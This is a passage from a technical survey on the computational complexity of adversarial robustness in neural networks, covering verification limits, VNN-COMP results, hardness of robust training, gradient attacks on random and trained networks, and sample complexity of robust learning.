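An incomplete verifier computes bounds without splitting. It runs in polynomial time and never certifies an unsafe input as safe, but it often returns "unknown". In the example it would return "unknown" for any threshold between 2 and 3, and better slopes would not help. When all three inputs are 1/2, every ReLU receives 0, and the relaxation allows each to output 1/2, which adds up to 3. The two-sided relaxation with all permitted slopes is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between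 l and u, so no convex relaxation that treats each unit separately can give a bound below 3.

Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that this limit applies to a wide family of verifiers, and called it a convex relaxation barrier. They computed the best bound that unit-by-unit relaxation allows for networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. This bound closed little of the gap between the robustness that existing verifiers could prove and the robustness estimated from attacks. A verifier can get past the barrier by splitting, or by relaxing several units jointly, as the cutting plane in the example does.

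### Results of the verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each instance has a network, a set of inputs and a property. To solve it, a tool must prove the property or produce a counterexample within a time limit. In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first of seven ranked tools and solved 2,575 instances in the main track, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It won again in 2026, against twelve other tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 instances solved. Researchers at Stony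 Brook University had the AI system Claude Code write it over two months.

The networks in both editions had between about a hundred and 138 million parameters. These are some of the winner's results in 2026:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
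| Random 3-SAT formulas written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Photographs, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Photographs, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Photographs, VGGNet16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| Photographs, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The overall rate depends heavily on which instances people propose. Without safeNLP, which makes up almost a third of the main track, it would be 91%. A network's size alone doesn't determine the difficulty. The winner solved every instance for the largest network, though in some of them the adversary can change only one pixel. The transformers were much harder, even though they are about 1,800 times smaller. The 3-SAT instances resemble those in the hardness proofs, but their formulas have at most 100 variables, few enough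 for modern solvers to handle despite the exponential growth.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs a standard attack and then an incomplete verifier, shows how much splitting contributes. On safeNLP it found all 662 known counterexamples but only 161 of the winner's 418 proofs. On the hardest photograph benchmark it found all 11 known counterexamples but none of the winner's 27 proofs.

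The networks in that last benchmark had undergone certified training, which adjusts the weights so that simple bounds are tight. Even so, α,β-CROWN failed to decide 2,994 of 60,000 instances within 1,000 seconds each. The failure rate was highest, at 14%, for a wide CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 per pixel value. For the same kind of network trained at 8/255, the rate was 1.3%, but accuracy on unaltered photographs was 58% instead of 85%. Training can therefore make certification much easier, but it can also make the network considerably less accurate.

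A claim of safety takes longer to check than a counterexample, so some false claims may go unnoticed. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, far more than the winner. Ladner and colleagues caution that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because its designers had removed most instances with adversarial examples. In another benchmark, the designers planted counterexamples where standard attacks would miss them. The winner found 45 of these and gave one incorrect answer, while SuperSimple found none. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs of safety that others can check.

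### Finding robust parameters

A verifier examines a network that already exists, whereas training has to choose its parameters θ, the weights and biases. For a single input x, the exact robust training problem is to decide whether

there is a permitted θ such that, for every z in U(x), f_θ(z) = f_θ(x).

The restriction to permitted values of θ is essential, because otherwise one could set all the weights to zero and the network would give every input the same label. In practice, an accuracy requirement rules this out. Marro and Lombardi instead let the instance include an efficient test of which parameters are permitted, and they proved that the problem is Sigma-2-P-complete for ReLU networks.

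Soltanalian's network, whose score over a box exceeds a threshold exactly when a 3-SAT formula is satisfiable, shows why it is this hard. We divide the formula's variables into two groups, u and v. Each variable in v remains an input between 0 and 1. Each variable in u becomes the output of an added unit with no incoming connections, so the output equals the unit's bias. In the test, these biases can only be 0 or 1, and all other parameters are fixed.

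Let x be the point where every input is 1/2. The score at x is not above the threshold as long as at least one clause contains a variable from v. For given biases, some input in the box raises the score above the threshold exactly when some assignment to v makes the formula true, so the biases are robust at x exactly when every assignment to v makes it false. Deciding whether some u makes a 3-SAT formula false for every v is a standard Sigma-2-P-complete problem, so choosing robust biases is at least as hard.

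Sigma-2-P is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, in which each level allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for every". Researchers generally conjecture that every level contains problems that the levels below it don't. If so, in the worst case robust training is harder than attacking, and it would remain hard even with a subroutine that solved any attack problem in one step.

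### What the asymmetry explains

Marro and Lombardi suggest that this gap is one reason attackers keep breaking new defences, such as defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2016. Marro and Lombardi argue that the gap should matter in practice, because solvers do much worse on "there is, for every" formulas than on ordinary satisfiability. Adversarial training also has this "there is, for every" structure, because it searches for parameters that minimise the loss on the worst alteration.

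The theorem supports the limited conclusion that better attacks and faster verifiers would not be enough to make robust training easy for all networks. It doesn't explain why attacks are easy and defences are hard in practice. If attacks were easy on every network, P would equal NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, and robust parameters would be easy to find as well. The observed combination must therefore depend on special properties of the networks that people train, which the theorem doesn't consider. For example, if a restricted family of networks had an efficient exact verifier, robust training within that family would be in NP, since one could guess the parameters and run the verifier. Training could still be NP-hard, and attacking would then be easier than training for a reason that the theorem doesn't cover.

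A worst-case hardness result may imply little for practice. Abrahamsen and colleagues proved in 2021 that finding weights that fit given data is also extremely hard for ReLU networks in the worst case, yet gradient descent routinely trains accurate ones. The theorem on robust training also concerns exact robustness, which allows no adversarial example near x, whereas a learner that only needs a low robust error can fail at some inputs. When attackers break a defence, they show that one method returned parameters that were not robust, but robust parameters may still exist.

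Marro and Lombardi mention other advantages of the attacker. An attacker can focus on one input and probe the finished model, while the defender has to protect many inputs without losing accuracy.

### A defence that reverses the asymmetry

A defender can also wait until an input arrives to check robustness. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack method runs an exact attack with radius ε on each incoming input. If the attack finds an input with a different label within that radius, the system flags the incoming input and passes it to a person or a slower model. Otherwise, it outputs the network's label.

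Suppose an adversary changes x by at most ε and obtains z, which has a different label. Distance is symmetric, so x is a differently labelled input within ε of z. The exact attack on z will find x or another such input, and the system will flag z. An adversary limited to radius ε can therefore never obtain a wrong label without a flag.

Running this defence is NP-hard, because every query requires an exact attack. An adversary who may use a larger radius ε′ must find a z within ε′ of x that has a wrong label and shares that label with every input within ε of z. This problem has the "there is, for every" form, and Marro and Lombardi proved that it is Sigma-2-P-complete, so the defender has the easier problem. A polynomial-time defence can't achieve this advantage, because attacking any polynomial-time classifier is in NP.

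The guarantee has drawbacks. The system flags every honest input that lies within ε of a change of label, and an adversary who only wants to cause flags can easily do so. The hardness for larger radii is again worst-case, and Marro and Lombardi expect attacks to be easy in practice when ε′ is much larger than ε. The defender also has to solve an NP-hard problem for every input. In Marro and Lombardi's experiments, on networks with at most about 80,000 parameters, the exact solver failed to establish the optimal distance for 12% of handwritten digits and 16% of photographs. Replacing the solver with an ordinary attack saves time but loses the guarantee, since the attack may miss an adversarial example. An incomplete verifier would preserve the guarantee but flag more honest inputs.

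### Quantifiers over inputs and over weights

Attack, certification and Counter-Attack fit a general pattern that Wurm described in September 2026. Linear conditions describe a ReLU unit with input z and output y, since either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z < 0 and y = 0. Joining the descriptions of all units with "and" gives a formula for the whole network that is about as long as the network's own description. A property of the network then consists of this formula and some linear conditions, with quantifiers ("there is" or "for every") in front. Sontag's 1985 theorem covers such sentences about addition of real numbers and places them at the level of the polynomial hierarchy determined by their alternating quantifiers.

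| Property | Quantifiers | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| An adversarial example exists | There is an input | NP-complete |
| No adversarial example exists | For every input | coNP-complete |
| Raising an input never lowers the score | For every pair of inputs | coNP-complete |
| The output reveals nothing about a private part of the input | For every pair of inputs | coNP-complete |
| A backdoor trigger exists | There is a trigger such that, for every input | Sigma-2-P-complete |
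| Some small error in the weights causes a violation | There are weights and an input | Complete for the existential theory of the reals |

A backdoor trigger is a pattern that forces the label an attacker wants whenever it appears in an input. Detecting triggers is Sigma-2-P-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it using robustness checks unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Wurm's proof requires the trigger's values to come from a fixed finite set. If they could vary continuously, the attacker could set a variable to 1/2, and Wurm's network would treat both the variable and its negation as false.

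The problem in the last row is not known to be in the polynomial hierarchy. The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. A problem is complete for it if each can be reduced to the other. The class of problems that reduce to it contains NP and is probably larger, partly because solutions need not have a short description. For example, the equations w = y and wy = 2 force w to be √2 or −√2, neither of which is a fraction. For a fixed network, by contrast, if an adversarial example exists, then there is one whose coordinates are short fractions.

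Products such as wy appear as soon as the weights are unknown. This is why Wurm's hardness result holds even for networks without ReLUs, although these are easy to verify when the weights are fixed. The proof starts from systems with only two kinds of constraint, a + b = c and ab = 1. These systems remain hard to solve when each variable is restricted to a very short interval, so the result also covers very small errors in the weights.

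Robust training also quantifies over weights, yet Marro and Lombardi place it in Sigma-2-P. The two results are compatible because their membership result treats the weights θ as a string of bits that an algorithm can guess. If the weights can be arbitrary real numbers, the problem is to decide whether some choice of weights satisfies a condition for every real input, which belongs to the second level of a corresponding hierarchy over the reals. Wurm places the related problem of repairing a faulty network at that level.

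### Finite precision

Computers round numbers, so a proof about exact real numbers may not hold for the program that runs. At the 2025 competition, the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. In 2026 they evaluated every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If a counterexample's output missed the violation by no more than 10^(−4), the tool still earned points, but the counterexample couldn't refute another tool's proof.

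Rounding doesn't remove the hardness, since Marro and Lombardi's NP-completeness result already assumes inputs with a fixed number of bits. Wurm cites work by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer on networks that use fixed-point or floating-point numbers, with properties stated in terms of strings of bits. Verifying these properties is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which contains the polynomial hierarchy.

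### Networks applied repeatedly

A neural controller acts repeatedly on a state that its earlier actions have changed. Bournez and colleagues modeled such loops in *Iterated Narrow Networks* (November 2026) using ReLU networks that receive their own output as the next input. Their networks have four inputs, four outputs and at most four units per layer. They asked whether some starting point in a given box leads to a given target region within T steps.

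If T is at most polynomial in the size of the instance, the problem is NP-complete, because T copies of the network in sequence form one ordinary deep network. If the instance gives T in binary, it can be short even when T is enormous, since 2^999 has only a thousand binary digits. The problem is then complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be checked in exponential time. NEXP is known to be larger than P, so in this case no polynomial-time algorithm exists, whether or not P equals NP. With no limit on T, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly for every network.

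The proof builds a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Two of the four numbers store the tape to the left and right of the machine's current position, again as base-4 digits 1 and 3. One of these two also stores the machine's internal state. A third number is working space. The network simulates each step of the machine in a fixed number of passes.

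Most points in the box don't encode a tape, and any continuous function that converts them all into valid encodings must send them all to the same one. The fourth number instead records whether the simulation has read an invalid digit. It starts at 0, rises at the first such digit, and never falls again. If the target region requires it to be 0, only starting points that behave like real tapes can reach the target. Deciding whether any of them does then amounts to deciding whether the machine ever halts, which Turing proved undecidable in 1936.

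The simulation requires numbers with unlimited digits, since the tape has no fixed length. On a computer that stores each of the four numbers in 64 bits, the loop has at most 2^256 states and must eventually repeat one. The problem then becomes decidable, because an algorithm could in principle follow every starting point until a state repeats, but 2^256 is far too many states to search.

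## Why simple attacks work although the problem is NP-hard

The hardness proofs use networks whose weights encode a logical formula. In practice, weights start as random numbers, and gradient descent adjusts them to fit training data. For networks both before and after this training, theorists have found conditions under which a very small, easily computed change to the input flips the label.

### One gradient step on a random network

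Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied a network with n inputs, k hidden units and the score

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_j ψ(w_j·x).

Here ψ is the activation function, such as the ReLU. Each a_j is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the coordinates of each w_j are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/n. The label is the sign of f(x). The input x is any fixed vector of Euclidean length √n, which is typical for n numbers of size about 1. The proof rests on three estimates, each of which holds with high probability:

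1. The score has constant size. Every w_j·x is a standard Gaussian number, so f(x) adds k terms of constant size with random signs, and such a sum grows like √k. Dividing by √k leaves a number that depends on neither n nor k.
2. The gradient of f at x has constant length, by a similar calculation.
3. The gradient changes slowly. If ψ is smooth, the second derivative of f in a direction u is (1/√k) Σ a_j (w_j·u)² ψ″(w_j·x). Since (w_j·u)² is about 1/n, this is typically about 1/n too. The worst direction can exceed the typical one by a factor of about √n, because there are exponentially many directions to consider. Up to logarithmic factors, moving a distance r therefore changes the gradient by at most r/√n.

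At distances much shorter than √n, f is thus almost linear. A step of length |f(x)|/|∇f(x)|, against the gradient if the score is positive and along it if the score is negative, brings the score close to zero, and a slightly longer step flips the label. The step length is constant, whereas the input has length √n.

For a wide ReLU network, the variance of f(x) and the squared length of the gradient are both about 1/2, so the length of the required step is distributed roughly like the absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable. It is below 2 in about 95% of cases. An input with 10,000 coordinates has length 100, so a change of 2% of that length is usually enough.

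Near-linearity also means that no change much shorter than the gradient step can flip the label, so the gradient at x gives an almost optimal attack. In a network built from a formula, by contrast, the attacker has to find a good corner among the exponentially many corners of a box.

The theorem supports Goodfellow and colleagues' suggestion that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. It is also compatible with the later finding that attacks cross many boundaries between linear regions. When a ReLU switches on or off, the gradient changes by a_j w_j/√k, a vector of length about 1/√k, so a path can cross many boundaries while the gradient barely changes.

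### Wider, deeper and convolutional networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first result of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They showed that following the gradient in many small steps flips the label within a distance of about |x|/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof needs the gradient to stay long, but not nearly constant. At every point near x, a substantial fraction of the units in each layer is on. Because the layers shrink, the weights from any such set of units can still produce a change in every direction of the next layer, so the gradient cannot become short.

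Bubeck and colleagues dropped the assumption of shrinking layers for networks with one hidden layer, but left open ReLU networks with about as many units as inputs, and networks whose width is exponential in n. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers. Its bounds depend on bottlenecks, because the narrowest layer up to a given point limits the dimension of the set of values that can reach later layers, and so the number of cases the proof has to control there.

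Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, then removed the upper limit on the width. They showed that f is almost linear along the gradient, but did not prove this for all other directions. Even this is difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as f. With one hidden layer, however, the activation terms in the gradient depend on the first-layer weights W only through Wx, the inputs to the hidden units. Fixing Wx leaves the part of W that acts on directions perpendicular to x random and independent of Wx, so one can compute the joint distribution of the scores before and after the gradient step.

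Image classifiers usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position of the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved that random networks of this kind have adversarial examples, but gave no algorithm for finding them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proved that one gradient step finds one with probability at least 95%. The main step in the proof is to bound how much a random convolution can stretch its input. A Fourier decomposition splits the convolution into many small random matrices that act separately, and standard estimates apply to each.

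| Result | Random networks | Condition on the width | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer much narrower than the last | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, smooth activation | Less than exponential in n | One step |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU | Between about n log² n and exp(n^0.24) | One step |
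| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | Narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | One step |
| Montanari and Wu | General activations, fixed depth | All widths grow with n, at any rate | One step |
| Daniely | Convolutional ReLU, fixed depth | No upper limit | None given |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activation, fixed depth | Little increase from layer to layer | One step |

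A limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues showed that if the number of layers grows like a suitable power of n, a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples. Montanari and Wu point out that this network gives every input the same label. A very deep network that often gives each label would still have adversarial examples near most inputs, but Montanari and Wu expect its score to be rougher, so a single gradient step might miss these examples.

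### Why training can produce non-robust networks

A network's weights are random before training, but afterwards they depend on the data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) showed in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that gradient descent can fail to move the decision boundary away from the training examples even when a robust network exists.

Their starting point is a theorem of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky about gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Suppose a ReLU network with one hidden layer trains on examples (x_i, y_i), with y_i = ±1, under the logistic or the exponential loss, and at some point classifies them all correctly with small enough loss. The weights and biases θ then grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of a solution of the first-order optimality conditions, known as the KKT conditions,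 for the problem

minimise |θ|² subject to y_i f_θ(x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

Training thus tends to find small weights among those that fit the data, although the loss does not penalise large ones. This tendency is called an implicit bias. For a linear classifier, it maximises the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. Vardi and colleagues give an example that shows why this does not hold for ReLU networks.

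Take n training inputs, where x_i has the value √n in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere, and let half of them have each label. Two networks with one hidden unit per example both give every training input the score y_i:

- Network A: f(x) = Σ y_j ReLU(2 x_j·x/n − 1)
- Network B: f(x) = Σ y_j ReLU(x_j·x/n)

In network A, the unit that belongs to x_i receives 1, and all the others receive −1. Flipping the label requires a change of length at least √n/2, because any shorter change leaves x_i's unit on and the others off. Network B has smaller weights and no biases, but at x_i all the other units receive 0, so any increase switches them on. If y_i = 1, an attacker can add 4/n times the sum of all inputs with the opposite label. This raises the input of each of the n/2 negative units by 4/n, which lowers the score by 2, from 1 to −1. The change has length 2√2, whatever n is. With 10,000 inputs, a change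 of length about 2.8 is enough to flip network B's label, while network A withstands any change shorter than 50.

The general theorem covers m training inputs x_i of length √n that are almost perpendicular to each other. It requires m ≤ (n + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute value of x_i·x_j for i ≠ j. If each label makes up a constant fraction of the examples, some change of length at most a constant times √(n/m) makes the limiting network misclassify any given training input. This holds for any number of hidden units and any starting point from which training succeeds. The length is constant when p is bounded and m is proportional to n. For about √n/log n random inputs, it is about n^(1/4), which is far below the inputs' length of √n.

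The same vector z, a multiple of Σ y_i x_i, works for all examples: it is subtracted from those labelled +1 and added to those labelled −1. The proof uses the KKT conditions, which make each unit's weight vector a weighted sum of training inputs. In a positive unit, meaning one with a positive output weight, the coefficients are positive for inputs labelled +1 and negative for inputs labelled −1. In a negative unit, the signs are reversed. Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, subtracting z lowers the input to every positive unit and raises the input to every negative unit. Some negative units may be off at first, so for an example labelled +1, the first part of the change brings them all to the point of switching on, and the rest drives the score below zero.

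In experiments with random inputs and random labels, the same direction still worked when m was well above the limit. Vardi and colleagues used up to n^1.5 training examples, with n between 100 and 1,000. At least 92% of the examples had nearly the smallest margin, and a single change much shorter than √n flipped the classification of all of these. Increasing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

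### Later results on trained networks

The theorem covers only training inputs, and there must be fewer of them than dimensions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both limits for data in clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular and about √n apart. Once the training set has slightly more examples than there are clusters, gradient flow that reaches a small loss converges to a network with a small error on new inputs. Yet a single change, which is much shorter than √n and depends only on the data distribution, flips the labels the network gives to new inputs. A different network of the same kind would classify these data accurately and robustly.

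*Feature Averaging* (2024) attributes non-robustness on similar data to gradient descent, which makes each hidden unit learn a weighted average of the cluster features, whereas each unit of network A specialises in one feature.

Networks are also vulnerable when their training data occupy only a few of the available dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, 2023) showed that standard training then leaves large gradients perpendicular to the data. Each training step changes a unit's weight vector by a combination of training inputs, so the perpendicular part keeps its random initial value. The network therefore stays as vulnerable in those directions as a random one. Starting from smaller weights or penalising large weights during training reduces this vulnerability.

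Implicit bias can also favour robustness. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, cite a proof by Min and Vidal that gradient flow finds robust networks for clustered data if the networks use a polynomial version of the ReLU instead of the usual one. However, their own theorem shows that ordinary gradient descent can approach the most robust solution extremely slowly. They analysed a network of two ReLUs trained on two points, −1 and 1, with opposite labels, for which the most robust boundary is at 0. Once the network classifies both points correctly, the boundary approaches 0, but for almost every starting point its distance from 0 after t steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t.

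The boundary converges slowly because it lies at (b2 − b1)/(w1 − w2), where w1, w2 and b1, b2 are the weights and biases of the two units. After t training steps, the numerator is close to a constant that depends on the starting point, while the denominator grows only like ln t because the gradients of the exponential loss shrink as the weights grow. Halving the boundary's distance from 0 therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Smorodinsky and colleagues consider it highly improbable that larger networks converge faster, but they have no proof. In their example, a boundary at 0.1 would give 90% of the best possible margin, so slow convergence matters most when training starts far from the best solution.

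The theorems about trained networks all assume a single hidden layer and ordinary training. Adversarial training optimises a different loss and can produce networks that withstand an attack of one gradient step reasonably well. Bubeck and colleagues note that Madry and colleagues still broke such networks with attacks of several steps, and that training on those stronger attacks made networks more robust. There is little theoretical understanding of why several steps succeed where one fails.

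### How far the attacks are from the optimum

Adversarial examples for real images lie at distances similar to those in the theory for random networks. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They scaled each 784-pixel image x to length 28, which makes |x|/√n, the distance scale in the theory, equal to 1. For most of 1,000 test images, gradient descent found an adversarial example at a distance of a few units.

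An attack can succeed and still miss a much closer adversarial example. But on the small networks that Marro and Lombardi checked with an exact solver, the best attacks found adversarial examples whose distance from the input was, on average, within a few percent of the minimum. This average is evidence about typical inputs, and the error could still be large on a few.

### Concentration of measure

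Another explanation of vulnerability depends on the distribution of inputs and applies to every classifier. Suppose the n coordinates of an input are independent random values, and the classifier makes errors on a set A of inputs with total probability ε. Let D(x) be the smallest number of coordinates that an adversary must change to move x into A. Changing one coordinate changes D by at most 1. By McDiarmid's inequality, D therefore falls t or more below its average with probability at most e^(−2t²/n), and the same bound applies to rising t or more above it.

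Since D is 0 with probability ε, its average cannot exceed √(n ln(1/ε)/2). With 10,000 coordinates and an error rate of 1%, the average is at most 152, or 1.5% of the coordinates. Twice that number of changes is enough to reach an error from 99% of inputs. This is called concentration of measure, because almost all the probability lies close to any set that isn't too improbable.

The argument shows that a nearby error exists but not how to find it, and searching all sets of 152 coordinates is infeasible. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody gave the first polynomial-time attack of this kind, and Etesami and colleagues reduced the number of changes to the optimal order in *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019). A simplified version goes through the coordinates one at a time. Let p be the probability of ending in A if the coordinates processed so far stay fixed and the rest are random, so p starts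 at ε. At each coordinate, the attacker finds the value that gives the highest p. The attacker switches to that value if keeping the original would make p smaller than e^(−λ) times this maximum, where λ is a small number. Otherwise, the attacker leaves the coordinate unchanged.

This procedure always ends in A, because p never falls to 0 and must be 0 or 1 once every coordinate is fixed. To count the changes, we follow ln p:

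- If the attacker changed nothing, p would on average stay the same from one coordinate to the next.
- Each change makes ln p larger by more than λ than it would otherwise have been.
- Random variation in the coordinates can lower the average of ln p, but the rule confines the variation to a range of width λ, so by a lemma of Hoeffding the loss is at most λ²/8 per coordinate.

In total, ln p rises from ln ε to 0, so λ times the expected number of changes is at most ln(1/ε) + nλ²/8. Choosing λ = √(8 ln(1/ε)/n) limits the expected number of changes to √(n ln(1/ε)/2), the same bound that McDiarmid's inequality gave for the average of D. A real attacker has to estimate p by completing the input at random many times and checking how often the classifier errs, which takes polynomial time if ε is not too small. The proof in *Computational Concentration of Measure* also accounts for the errors in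 these estimates.

The attack uses no gradients and works on any classifier, including networks built from logical formulas. It doesn't contradict NP-hardness, because it succeeds on average over random inputs and with a generous number of changes, while the NP-hard problem concerns one given input and an exact limit. The main weakness of this explanation is that it assumes independent coordinates, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related. Daniely and Schacham also object that a result about every classifier cannot explain the tasks on which people are robust, which are the tasks where adversarial examples are surprising.

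For convolutional networks, Daniely applies concentration to the weights instead of the inputs. If each position of the image holds a vector of several numbers, rotating all these vectors in the same way has the same effect as redrawing the random first-layer weights, so a fixed input behaves like a randomly rotated one. If the activations are odd functions, such as tanh, the network's score changes sign when its input does. At least half of all rotated versions then have a score of 0 or more, and at least half have a score of 0 or less. By concentration on the set of rotations, almost every version is close to both groups, and so is the original input.

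### Attacks without access to the weights

Computing a gradient normally requires the model's weights, but many deployed systems return only labels. An attacker can still learn about the classifier by querying it, and with unlimited queries would know its behaviour completely. Gluch and Urbanke's *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) therefore treats the attacker's knowledge as a matter of degree. It defines the query complexity of an attack as the number of queries needed to find adversarial examples reliably, and proves a lower bound on it in terms of the entropy of the decision boundary, which measures how uncertain the attacker is about the boundary's position.

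A counting argument gives a lower bound on the number of queries needed by an attacker who is uncertain about the classifier. Suppose the classifier is random from the attacker's point of view, and any fixed alteration works with probability at most p. An attacker who sees q labels, each with two possible values, can see at most 2^q different sequences of labels, and so chooses among at most 2^q alterations. The probability of success is at most 2^q p, so an attack that works half the time needs at least log₂(1/p) − 1 queries.

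For example, suppose a linear classifier has n weights that point in a random direction, and the attacker uses a change twice as long as the shortest one that works. The change must then lie within 60 degrees of the best direction, and a fixed direction does so with probability at most e^(−n/8). For a CIFAR-10 photograph, n = 3,072 and the attacker needs at least 553 queries, which is a modest obstacle. An attacker can estimate all the weights with a number of queries roughly proportional to n by searching for the boundary along each coordinate in turn.

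The bound also depends on the attacker knowing little about the data. In the setting of Vardi and colleagues, anyone who has the training data can compute the direction Σ y_i x_i without any queries, and Frei and colleagues showed that knowing the data distribution can be enough. Limiting queries gives little protection in such cases. Every efficient attacker fails on some constructed tasks, but these constructions rely on cryptographic assumptions instead of a limit on queries.

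*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) considers a perfect adversary, which uses at most q(m) queries to find an adversarial example for each of m inputs that has one, whatever the inputs and whichever classifier in a class H is attacked. If the adversary chooses all its queries in advance, the labels at those q(m) points determine which of the m inputs are vulnerable. If H has VC dimension d, it can label q(m) points in at most about q(m)^d ways, so when q(m) is small there are few possible patterns of robust errors on the sample. A perfect adversary that needs few queries therefore implies that robust learning needs few examples.

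## How many examples robust learning needs

Suppose that a learner has unlimited computation, so it can always find the best classifier in a class H for a given training set. The only limit is then the number m of training examples. The natural rule in this setting is RERM, which returns a classifier in H with the fewest robust errors on the training set. RERM is the formal counterpart of adversarial training.

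If U(x) contains only x, RERM minimises the ordinary number of training errors, which works well when m is large compared with the VC dimension d. Every classifier in H then has nearly the same error rate on the sample as on new data, a property called uniform convergence, so the classifier with the fewest training errors is nearly the best in H. Early theoretical work on robust learning also relied on uniform convergence, but for robust errors it can fail even if d = 1.

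### A class that no proper learner can learn

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs a class of VC dimension 1 and a perturbation map for which every proper learner, including RERM, fails no matter how many examples it receives.

Suppose the inputs x_i all have the correct label +1, and their sets U(x_i) are infinite and don't overlap. For each subset B of these inputs, we pick one point from U(x_i) for every x_i in B, and never pick the same point twice, even for different subsets. The classifier h_B outputs −1 at the points picked for B and +1 everywhere else, so it has a robust error at every input in B and at none of the others.

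No two of these classifiers output −1 at the same point. To shatter two points, the class would need one classifier that outputs −1 at both and another that outputs −1 at only one, and these two would both output −1 at the same point. So the class can't shatter two points, and d = 1. Yet the robust errors can form any pattern, since B can be any subset.

The construction that makes proper learners fail uses 3m inputs and only the classifiers h_B for which B has exactly m members. The data distribution is uniform over 2m of the inputs, chosen at random. The classifier whose B consists of the other m inputs has zero robust error on this distribution. A learner that sees m examples leaves at least 2m inputs unseen, and at least half of those are in the distribution's support. A proper learner must output some h_B, and its best choice is a B that contains only unseen inputs. On average, at least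 m/2 of the m inputs in B are in the support, so the average robust error is at least (m/2)/(2m) = 1/4.

A larger sample would solve this problem. Montasser and colleagues therefore combined such constructions for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with its own inputs. A classifier built for one value of m outputs −1 on the original inputs of every other construction, so a learner gains nothing by choosing it for a problem from another construction. The combined class still has VC dimension 1, and for every sample size it contains a problem on which proper learners fail.

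An improper learner can easily solve these problems. Since no two classifiers built for the same m err at the same point, a majority vote of any three has no robust errors on the data. The vote isn't in the class, because every member has m inputs with a robust error.

### Learning by boosting

The 2019 paper also gives an improper learner that works for every perturbation map and every class with finite d. Its sample bound depends on the dual VC dimension d*, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped. That is, d* is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every combination of +1 and −1 labels occurs on some input. It is at most 2^(d+1) − 1, and some classes reach this limit, but for halfspaces it is about d.

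The learner has four steps:

1. Run RERM on every subset of the training set whose size is a certain constant times d.
2. List all allowed alterations of the training inputs, with their correct labels. The list may be infinite, but two alterations with the same correct label are interchangeable if all the classifiers from step 1 agree on them. At most about m^(d·d*) distinct alterations remain.
3. Apply boosting, which repeatedly raises the weight of the alterations that the classifiers chosen so far have mislabelled, and then adds a classifier from step 1 whose weighted error is below 1/3. After enough rounds, the majority vote is right on every alteration in the list.
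4. Draw about d* of the chosen classifiers at random. With a suitable draw, their majority vote is still right on the whole list.

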